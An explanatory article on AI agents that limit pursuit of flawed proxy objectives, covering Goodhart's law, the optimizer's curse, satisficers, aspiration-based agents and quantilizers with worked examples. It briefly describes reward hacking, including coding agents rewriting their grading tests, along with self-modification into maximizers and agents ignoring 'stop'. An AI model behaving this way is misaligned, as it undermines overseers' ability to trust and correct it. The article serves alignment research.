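# Agents That Limit the Pursuit of Their Own Possibly Flawed Objectives

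## Why an agent can do worse by fully optimizing a flawed objective

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, whether a person, a company or a piece of software. The standard model of a rational agent is the expected-utility maximizer. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. The model doesn't specify where the utilities come from. Somebody has to write them down, or a learning algorithm has to infer them from examples, and either way they may differ from what the designers or users had in mind. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed various agents that limit how far they pursue their objectives, for example by settling for a good enough outcome or by handing doubtful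 decisions to a person. These proposals all start from the worry that an agent may do a great deal of harm by pursuing a slightly wrong objective effectively.

The true objective, V, is what the designers or users want, and nobody has written it down exactly. The proxy objective, U, is the agent's imperfect stand-in for V. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under U. Proxies are common. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. As another example, suppose some friends want a good evening and ask an assistant to book them a dinner, but the assistant has only the star ratings on a review site to go on. V is how good the evening turns out to be, and U is the restaurant's rating.

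If the assistant picks a well-rated place in the neighbourhood, the friends will probably eat well. Problems start when it pushes the rating as high as it can. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective when it is optimized hard. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse under this name. The first is that maximizing the proxy U raises the true objective V less than maximizing V would, which is a tautology. The second is that pushing U ever harder eventually makes V go down. This does not hold for every proxy, and the main difficulty is finding out when it does.

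### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which they model the proxy as the true value plus normally distributed noise, U = V + noise. For example, a restaurant at the top of a ratings list owes its place partly to its cooking and partly to luck, such as reviewers who happened to come on good nights. Choosing the highest-rated restaurant selects for both, so its true value will tend to fall short of its rating, as happens with any inexact measure.

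In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization takes the agent outside the range in which U and V were correlated. Among established restaurants rated between 3.5 and 4.6, an extra half star probably means better food. But an assistant that searches the whole country for a perfect 5.0 may choose a coffee cart with two reviews. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two causes. Someone may have fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of data, such as a straight line where the full curve bends. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

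Causal Goodhart occurs when an agent intervenes to raise a proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. If the assistant posts fifty glowing reviews of the pizzeria on the corner, the rating goes up but the pizza doesn't improve. Ratings had correlated with good evenings because good food led to both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version for chatbots. Long answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.

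Other agents may also game the measure, which is called adversarial Goodhart. For example, some restaurateurs buy reviews once they know that bookings follow ratings. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent can produce such an adversary itself, since a wide enough search over plans or programs will find some that game the measure.

By their account, the regressional mechanism tends to set in first as optimization power increases, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial mechanisms. Correcting for lucky ratings, however well, therefore does not protect against bought ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar escalation in language models trained against a learned or programmed score. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Under stronger optimization, the models drift toward outputs that were rare in the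 scorer's training data, and for these outputs length and flattery can raise the score more than substance does. Coding agents may also rewrite the tests that grade them.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

A numerical example illustrates the regressional mechanism. Suppose three restaurants are equally good, each with a true value of 0, and the assistant's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the assistant books the restaurant with the highest estimate, and the highest of three averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since the friends' evening is actually worth 0, the assistant overestimates its value by about 0.85 on average. This average overestimate grows to about 2.0 with 30 equally good restaurants and about 3.2 with 1,000.

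Smith and Winkler, who named this the optimizer's curse, also give figures for three options with different true values (*Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, 2007). When the values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

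Even if they are disappointed, the friends lose nothing by going to one of three equal restaurants. If the assistant has no other information and the noise is the same for every option, the highest estimate is still the best bet. Choosing it can do harm when the noise is unequal. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, gives an example in which five options are worth 10 each and the estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2, while five others are worth −20 each and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. These could be five familiar restaurants and five dreadful ones that opened last week. The best estimate among the familiar ones will be around 12, and about nine times in ten at least one of the new ones will beat it by luck. An assistant that always picks the highest estimate therefore averages about −17 per evening, while one that picked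 at random from all ten would average −5.

The usual remedy is Bayesian. The assistant starts with a prior belief about how good restaurants generally are and pulls each estimate toward it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. A perfect score from two reviews then counts for little. How well this works depends on the prior. Demski and Garrabrant object that the calculation is often intractable, and that trusting the result only makes sense if the prior included the truth among its possibilities. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a search over a very wide space is liable to find any flaws in the prior.

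The harm from optimizing a flawed proxy also depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this for the model U = V + error, where U is the proxy and V is the true value. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than V has, so that extreme overestimates are more common than exceptionally good restaurants, then among the top-rated options a higher rating goes with a lower true value. If V has the thicker tail, optimizing the proxy remains useful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

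### A bound, and why it rarely applies

There is a simple condition under which none of this matters much. Suppose that U and V differ by at most ε on every policy available to the agent, a policy being a complete plan of action. Let *a* be the policy with the highest U and *b* the policy with the highest V. Then

V(*a*) ≥ U(*a*) − ε ≥ U(*b*) − ε ≥ V(*b*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because *a* scores at least as well as *b* under U. So the maximizer loses at most 2ε compared with the best option. If every rating is within 0.3 stars of the evening's true worth, the friends can lose at most 0.6 stars. This happens when a restaurant worth 3.8 and one worth 4.4 are both rated 4.1, and the friends choose the worse one.

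Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a version for agents that act over many steps. If the error in utility is at most ε at each step, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and they show that this bound cannot be lowered. With utilities between 0 and 1, an agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2ε times that amount.

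Nobody can check a proxy on every policy, so people test it on familiar cases. A small average error on those cases barely limits the error elsewhere. If an option has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in testing, an error of 1,000 on that option adds only 0.001 to the average. An agent that sampled options the way the testers did would almost never choose it, but a maximizer would seek it out if the proxy overestimated its value.

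*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how optimizing a flawed proxy can reduce true value, using the example of a railway junction. Two switches give four possible settings. Three have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, has a true value of 0. The proxy matches the first three values exactly but assigns the collision 1.0. In one of the paper's models of optimization, an agent with power k multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(kU), where U is the setting's proxy value, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected true value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.38 at k = 5 and 0.26 at k = 10. As k increases without limit, the probability of a collision approaches 1 and the expected true value approaches 0.

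Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world whose states differ in value and where none is perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives V to its minimum. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a test would have to cover them all to rule out such a proxy. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. However, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

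A proxy can also produce large errors in ordinary cases, simply by leaving something out. We can adapt one of Neth's examples to the dinner. An evening has two features, food x and convenience y. V is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and time and money limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The rating covers only food, so U = x. Begin at x = y = 3, where V is 6. At first the assistant can improve the food without reducing convenience, and V climbs to about 6.6. After that, each gain in food reduces convenience by more than the food improves. At the maximum of U, the friends eat superbly but four hours from home, with x at about 4.25, y at 0, and V down to about 4.25.

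If they had begun at x = y = 2, where V is 4, they would still have come out slightly ahead. Neth's general condition for ending below the status quo is that the proxy ignores some feature that is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. That seems a modest assumption for most things people care about. The result covers only where optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins.

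### What an agent may doubt

An agent that knows its objective might be wrong can take this into account, but whether this helps depends on what the agent is unsure about.

The assistant may be unsure of facts, such as whether the kitchen is open on Mondays or whether the reviews predate a change of chef. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning handles this. The assistant may also be unsure which of several listed objectives is right, since the friends could care most about food, price, or quiet. It can then give each objective a probability and maximize the weighted average, but that average is itself a fixed objective that the assistant still maximizes. If it thinks each rating is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, the errors cancel in the average and it books the same table as before.

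A deeper doubt is whether the agent's method of weighing possible objectives is sound. The right objective may be missing from the agent's list, or its rule for assigning probabilities may be mistaken, and further averaging by the same rule will not reveal either fault. This doubt underlies what researchers call the hard problem of corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people correcting it.

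*Goodhart's Curse* introduces a third quantity, T, the formal target that the agent's estimate U approaches as the agent learns. Learning closes the gap between U and T but not any gap between T and V. In the article's example, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, its uncertainty protects people, because it treats their protests as evidence and heeds them. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty and concludes that brains want heroin most. After that, it learns nothing from a shout of "stop!"

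An agent can respond in four broad ways. It can limit how hard it optimizes, by settling for an option that is good enough or by choosing at random among good ordinary ones, which researchers call mild optimization. It can limit its effects, pursuing the task while changing as little as it can about what will be possible later. It can abstain, by doing nothing, stopping or asking. Or it can defer to people and let them correct it. All four are meant to work with an imperfect U, but each needs its own definitions, such as what counts as an "ordinary" action or a "large" effect, and *Goodhart's Curse* warns that strong optimization may well select for loopholes in those too.

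A limit also has to last if the agent can rewrite itself or build a successor. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor that reasons as it does. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that reason as it does in that respect. *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a threshold. A satisficer would approve of another satisficer as its successor, so it is reflectively consistent. But it might also approve of a maximizer that it expected to reach the threshold, so its satisficing is not reflectively stable.

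## Stopping at good enough: satisficing and aspiration levels

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a very capable AI system asked to paint one car pink. If the system optimizes mildly, it paints one car and then stops. It doesn't fill galaxies with pink cars or keep working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Mildness is different from low impact. A low-impact agent changes as little as possible apart from the car, but it may pursue that aim as hard as it can. It could search through bizarre plans for one that lowers its measured impact by another tiny fraction, and if the measure has a flaw, the search may well find it. A mild agent with no limit on its impact could still turn galaxies pink if the plan for doing so were easy. Yudkowsky recommends combining the two, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower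 it.

### Two ways to define "good enough"

The most familiar candidate for a mild agent is the satisficer, an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. A satisficer looks through its options until it finds one above its aspiration level, then takes it. It therefore doesn't have to compare every option, as *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out. Some researchers use aspiration levels mainly to reduce search. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, train agents to reach a target level of reward because finding the maximum takes a lot of exploration. Whether stopping early also protects people from a flawed objective depends on what has to meet the aspiration level.

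One approach is to cap the utility. The agent gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. But the agent can never be certain that the first car is pink. If a simple plan succeeds with probability 0.999, and a plan with spare paint, spare cars and armed guards succeeds with probability 0.9999, the second has the higher expected utility. The agent is still a maximizer, so it chooses the second plan, and its utility function gives no weight to the resources or side effects involved in gaining the extra 0.0009. Arbital's article argues that if using a little more energy always raises the chance of success slightly, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

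The alternative is to put the threshold on expected utility, so the agent accepts any plan that scores at least 0.95. The simple plan now passes, and the agent may carry it out and stop. But a plan that scores 0.99999999 by extreme means also passes. The rule doesn't specify how the agent chooses among the plans that pass, so it allows the agent to choose a mild plan but doesn't require it.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

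The researcher Stuart Armstrong used this gap to argue that satisficers may be no safer than maximizers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent whose utility U is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. The argument runs as follows:

1. The satisficer needs some way to bring expected U up to its threshold.
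2. Expected U is at least as high with a maximizer of U in the world as with an otherwise equivalent satisficer. The maximizer makes the best decision every time, while the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one.
3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that.
4. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, the rewrite may be simple where the strategy is complicated. Becoming a maximizer is then the easier route.

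The first three steps show only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer. The word "want" in the title depends on the fourth step, which assumes that the agent can easily rewrite itself and takes the easiest acceptable route. A satisficer that breaks ties differently, and whose current plan already reaches the threshold, has no reason to switch. Armstrong also allows an exception to the second step, where other agents penalize maximizers. The argument compares outcomes only by the proxy U. The maximizer may do far worse by the true objective V, but the satisficer doesn't consider that.

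A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximizer to reach her threshold, unless she can commit in advance to refusing the 9, in which case she plays exactly as a maximizer does. If her threshold were 8.5, she could stay as she was.

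Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's satisficer would accept absurd gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is above the threshold. Giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth would rule this gamble out, but an agent that maximizes this capped utility would again gain by raising its probability of making nine paperclips from 0.999 to 0.9999.

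### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) responded to Armstrong's argument by changing the agent's goal. A satisficer picking apples tries to pick at least a certain number, whereas their agent tries to pick that number on average, so it would fail at the task if it picked as many as possible. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, now leads SatisfIA, a project on such designs. Its agents receive aspirations, which are desired ranges for things they can measure. For instance, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

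An agent can easily hit a target on average while producing extreme outcomes. If it can achieve any expected total between a lowest and a highest value, it can meet any target in between by making a single random choice between minimizing and maximizing the total. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, warn that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature might randomize in this way between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own algorithm instead looks for moderate actions at every step.

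The agent first uses a model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals still possible for each action in each situation, a range called the feasibility interval. It then picks actions whose intervals allow it to meet its target, and after each action it adjusts the target for the next step.

Their example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take the bus, or stay at home. Walking always works, while the bus arrives before closing time in two cases out of three. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples. The feasibility interval is therefore 3 to 6 apples for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus, and staying at home yields 0.

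Suppose the target is 3.5 apples on average. Both trips can meet it. If the robot takes the bus, it notes that 3.5 lies three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. Should it reach the market, where it can get between 3 and 6, it again aims three quarters of the way up:

3 + ¾ × (6 − 3) = 5.25 apples.

It gets this average by buying two packs with probability ¾ and one pack with probability ¼. If the bus is late, it comes home with nothing. Overall it expects ⅔ × 5.25 + ⅓ × 0 = 3.5 apples, as required. If it walks, the target at the market remains 3.5, and it buys a second pack with probability 1/6.

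Dumas and Heitzig show that an agent can miss its target if it simply subtracts what it has already received from that target. An agent with a target of 10 that receives 15 by luck would then have to lose 5, which may be impossible. In their example the other branch yields exactly 10, so the average is 12.5 rather than 10. Rescaling avoids this because the agent allows for good and bad luck before it acts.

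If the goal is a range, the agent can rescale both ends. If a household wants 3 to 4 apples on average, a robot that takes the bus can aim for 4.5 to 6 at the market, where it may buy two packs. So the agent can still take the most extreme option at one step while keeping the whole task within its range. Something similar can happen when the target lies outside the intervals of the actions the agent is considering. With a target of 2.5, the robot might walk with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. If it walks, it must then buy as little as it can. In such cases the agent acts as a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. Heitzig and colleagues suggest computing the intervals from two more moderate policies to make this less extreme.

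### Choosing among the plans that meet the target

Since walking and taking the bus both average 3.5 apples, the designers can choose between them using other criteria, such as variance, which measures how widely the results scatter. The number of apples has a variance of 1.25 if the robot walks and 7.25 if it takes the bus, mainly because taking the bus sometimes yields none.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose several criteria aimed at safety. One compares the agent's behaviour with a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks. Another, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. Formally, it is the highest Shannon entropy (log *n* for *n* equally likely outcomes) that any policy could give to the future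 course of events.

If the robot walks to the market, it could at worst make two outcomes equally likely, one pack or two, so its disordering potential is log 2, or about 0.69. If it takes the bus, it may also miss the market, so it could make three outcomes equally likely, and the potential is log 3, or about 1.10. This criterion therefore also favours walking.

However, Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the lowest score, because a safety criterion is another proxy and strictly minimizing it could exploit its flaws. Instead, they let the agent choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−βg), where g is the score and β sets how strongly it counts. For β = 1 the robot walks 60% of the time, and for β = 5 about 88%. They also think the randomness itself offers some protection, because an adequate action chosen at random is unlikely to be harmful in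 some special way. Quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction of ordinary actions, rely on the same idea.

Criteria that seem likely to discourage extreme actions can still lead to them. Suppose an agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it penalizes large daily changes in its stock, it does nothing for four days and then has to pick 2, 6 and 6 on the last three. If it penalizes daily targets near the edge of what is feasible, it picks 6, 6 and 2 and then does nothing. Either way, it picks as much as possible on two days. Both criteria look only one step ahead, which is a reason to prefer measures such as disordering potential that take later steps into account.

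### Proofs and tests

Heitzig and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes the expected total equal the target if the target is feasible, the model of the world is correct, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier situation. The proof works backward from the end of the task. At each step, the endpoints of the current interval are the averages of the later intervals' endpoints, so if the target keeps the same relative position in each later interval, the average of the later targets equals the current one.

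Dima and colleagues extend the guarantee to several measurements at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measurements into a single score. At each step, it picks one action freely, using the safety criteria, and others that can pull the expected totals back toward the target. It then gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that the target allows. The computing time per step grows only linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measurements, *d*.

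To set up the calculation, the agent must find *d* + 1 suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues have no proof of how long this takes. In 1,000 simulated environments for each *d* from 1 to 8, each with ten steps and about a million possible endings, finding them took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average. This suggests that the method is computationally practical, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent that meets its targets serves the true objective better than a maximizer does.

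The guarantee is harder to achieve when the agent has to learn how its environment works. Dumas and Heitzig first trained agents that aimed for a fixed fraction λ of the way between their worst and best action at every step. The average reward rose in proportion to λ in a simple repeated choice among slot machines, but not in other settings. In one small example with a maximum of 20, the average was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 1/2 would average 5 instead of 10.

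They then trained agents to rescale a target from step to step, but the agents often missed the target. These agents need accurate estimates of what each action will yield, whereas an ordinary reward-maximizing learner only needs to rank its actions correctly. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents took the maximizing actions whatever their target was, and overshot. This matters for safety because the agents were designed never to maximize. The agents later learned to compensate by avoiding rewards toward the end of each episode. A revised version trained the upper and lower estimates separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, it did as well as simple subtraction in the slot-machine task and in a small boat-racing game, but it still did poorly at finding the exit of an empty grid.

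### Who sets the target, and who else may maximize

With aspirations, designers have to specify a range instead of something to maximize. This is easy in the apple example. The household eats 21 a week and wants 5 in reserve, so with *x* in stock it asks for 26 − *x*. It is harder for a proxy that fails when optimized too hard, because the designers need some idea of where it begins to fail. In the earlier dinner example, where the rating covered only food, the best evening had a food score of about 3.3. A target of 3.3 allows that evening but doesn't guarantee it, because the assistant could also choose a restaurant with equally good food and no convenience, which would halve the evening's value.

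An aspiration can also concern the probability of success. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig explains that his designs require a desired probability well below 100%, because pushing it ever higher would be maximization "through the backdoor". For the pink car, the range might be 0.90 to 0.95. But an agent could stay within that range by carrying out the plan with the armed guards 95% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. Capping an average doesn't exclude extreme plans, so most of the protection has to come from the safety criteria.

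A commenter on Heitzig's agenda doubted that a non-maximizing agent is a coherent idea, since any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. Heitzig replies that one can construct such a function for any program after the fact, by assigning 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, but that this doesn't mean the program found its action by searching for a maximum. This seems right, and it matters because the search is what finds a proxy's errors. Another commenter, Seth, objected that any highly competent agent whose goals conflict with people's is dangerous, whether it maximizes or not. Heitzig agrees that giving up maximization is not sufficient for safety, but considers it necessary.

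The designs also depend on a particular architecture. *Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) assumes that programmers hard-code the decision rule and keep it separate from the model of the world. This rules out using a single trained neural network to choose the actions, because such a network could learn to maximize during training.

Even a hard-coded rule doesn't settle what the agent may delegate. An upper limit gives it some reason not to delegate its shopping to an agent that buys as many apples as possible, because that agent would exceed the limit. But it could still hire one that maximizes the chance of buying a number within the range, and that agent might take measures as extreme as those of the one with the armed guards. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a rule against maximizing would also have to forbid causing others to maximize,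 but they leave this outside the scope of their project.

Yudkowsky wants the optimization done by any helper to count against the agent that built it, so that a mild agent could build only equally mild helpers. It is hard to say which optimization such a rule should count. Even a thermostat keeps part of the world at a chosen temperature, and within the agent's own reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as picking a good one at random. A helper may also keep running after the task is done. One of Armstrong's commenters describes a satisficer that reaches its threshold by building a helper to gather resources. The satisficer is then satisfied, but the helper keeps gathering unsupervised.

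## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions

A satisficer may take any plan that meets its threshold, including an extreme one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose rule fixes how likely it is to take each plan. It considers actions that people might ordinarily take and picks at random from those that score best under the proxy objective U. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. People who work on cancer almost never do that, so a quantilizer that draws on their ordinary behaviour is unlikely to do it either.

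### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a base distribution B, which gives each action *a* a probability B(*a*), such as how often a person would take it. They also choose a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by their expected U.
2. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities of the actions it has passed add up to q.
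3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

An action above the cut-off therefore gets the probability Q(*a*) = B(*a*)/q, and an action below it gets 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

We can try this on an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The model ordinarily gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives partial credit for a feature unrelated to quality, which C has a lot of, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, the worst answer, first.

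With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points. It then doubles these probabilities, so it gives answer C 4% of the time and answer A 96% of the time. Other values of q give these results:

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
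| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that have some probability under the base distribution. Between these extremes, it can do better on the true objective, V, than at either one. But average V peaks at about q = 0.5 and then falls by more than half as q shrinks, while average U, the proxy, keeps rising, so an operator who saw only the proxy scores would keep lowering q. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once.

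The agent doesn't need a complete list of actions. Commenters on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggest drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, or picking at random from the best few. Taking the best of N is about as risky as using q = 1/N, because an action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability.

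### The guarantee

Taylor's main result is an upper bound on how much harm a quantilizer can do compared with the base distribution. Let c(*a*) ≥ 0 be the expected harm from action *a*. The designers don't need to know c.

First, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(*a*) ≤ B(*a*)/q for every action. Actions above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, and those below it get no probability. If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent divides only part of its base probability by q.

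Second, the expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. Since no harm is negative, replacing each Q(*a*) with the larger B(*a*)/q can only raise the sum:

Σ Q(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ Σ (B(*a*)/q) c(*a*) = (1/q) × (expected harm under B).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

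Suppose that one ordinary action in a million leads to catastrophe. If c is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others, the expected harm equals the probability of catastrophe. With q = 0.01, this probability is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. If the catastrophic actions were spread evenly through the ranking, the risk would stay at one in a million. The worst case matters because actions that exploit a flaw in the proxy tend to rank high. A maximizer might then choose a catastrophic action every time, and so might a quantilizer with q set to one in a million, because its bound is 1.

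The guarantee doesn't require anyone to check individual actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks an apple at random will probably get a good one, even if they can't tell which is rotten.

The guarantee requires only that the average hidden harm under the base distribution be finite, and a rare action may be extremely harmful without making that average large. But it would be hard to show that the average is small if an action too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited harm. A commenter on Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) made the stronger claim that the guarantee disappears if there is no limit to the hidden harm an action can do. Jermyn doubts that useful bounds on that harm exist.

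The guarantee also covers only a single decision. The factor of 1/q can multiply when an agent quantilizes each of many decisions separately.

### Why no other rule scores higher under the same limit

Many other rules could keep an agent close to ordinary behaviour, but Taylor proved that none achieves a higher expected U while offering the same protection. The protection is that, for every non-negative cost function, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let P(*a*) be the probability that a rule takes action *a*.

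For any action *a*, the requirement has to hold for the cost function that is 1 for *a* and 0 for all other actions. Under that function, the rule's expected cost is P(*a*) and the base distribution's is B(*a*), so P(*a*) can be at most B(*a*)/q.

The quantilizer has the highest expected U of any rule within these caps. If a rule gives some probability to one action while a better-scoring action is still below its cap, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected U. The best rule therefore fills the top-scoring action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how the quantilizer assigns them.

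In the railway junction example of Cross and colleagues, the agent multiplied each setting's starting probability by e^(kU), which favours high scores more gradually than a cut-off does. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, extends Taylor's bound to any rule that reweights the base distribution in this way. Such a rule has an effective q equal to its average weight divided by its largest weight. At k = 10, the railway agent has an effective q of about 0.36, causes a collision 70% of the time and has an average U of 0.96. A quantilizer with the same q causes a collision just as often, but its average U is 0.97 because it chooses only the best of the safe settings the other 30% of the time.

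Both agents are dangerous, because the collision had a probability of one in four to begin with. The theorem concerns how to score as high as possible under U within a given limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is tight enough.

It does rule out some plausible alternatives, such as adding a penalty for unusual actions to U and taking the action with the best total. An agent following this rule always picks one action, which may have been very rare under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the problem is worst when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact angle then has a base probability of zero, so an agent that always picks one angle has no bound on its losses.

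### An adversary who chooses the hidden costs

A high U matters only if it brings a high V, and Taylor's result also has a version for V. Let V = U − c, where c is a hidden cost that is never negative. Suppose the designers know only that c averages at most *k* under the base distribution. They want the policy with the highest guaranteed V, so they imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then assigns the hidden costs within that limit.

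The adversary should put the whole cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the expected loss is *k*/q. For any given factor, the quantilizer has the highest expected U, so the best guarantee belongs to some quantilizer:

expected V ≥ expected U − *k*/q.

The result is the same if the proxy can also underestimate some actions and *k* limits the average size of the error, because the adversary gains nothing by making an action better than it looks.

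The formula gives a way to choose q. Take the assistant from the dinner example, and let the ratings of places where people ordinarily eat be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the assistant picks from the top fraction q, the average rating is 1 − q/2. If ratings exceed true quality by 0.02 on average, the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − 0.02/q.

This is 0.48 if the assistant imitates ordinary diners (q = 1), 0.80 at q = 0.2, and about −1 at q = 0.01. The best q is √(2*k*), which is 0.2 here. It rises as the proxy becomes less reliable, and once *k* reaches 0.5, the assistant does best by imitating ordinary diners.

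Sometimes the agent should not act at all. If the friends could stay at home and have an evening worth 0.9 for certain, they should not go out for a guaranteed 0.80. The average error would have to be below 0.005 for the guarantee to exceed 0.9. Tossing a coin between staying in and going out doesn't help, because it guarantees only the average of the two values. This reasoning requires knowing the value of doing nothing, which is easier for a dinner than for a system that runs a power grid.

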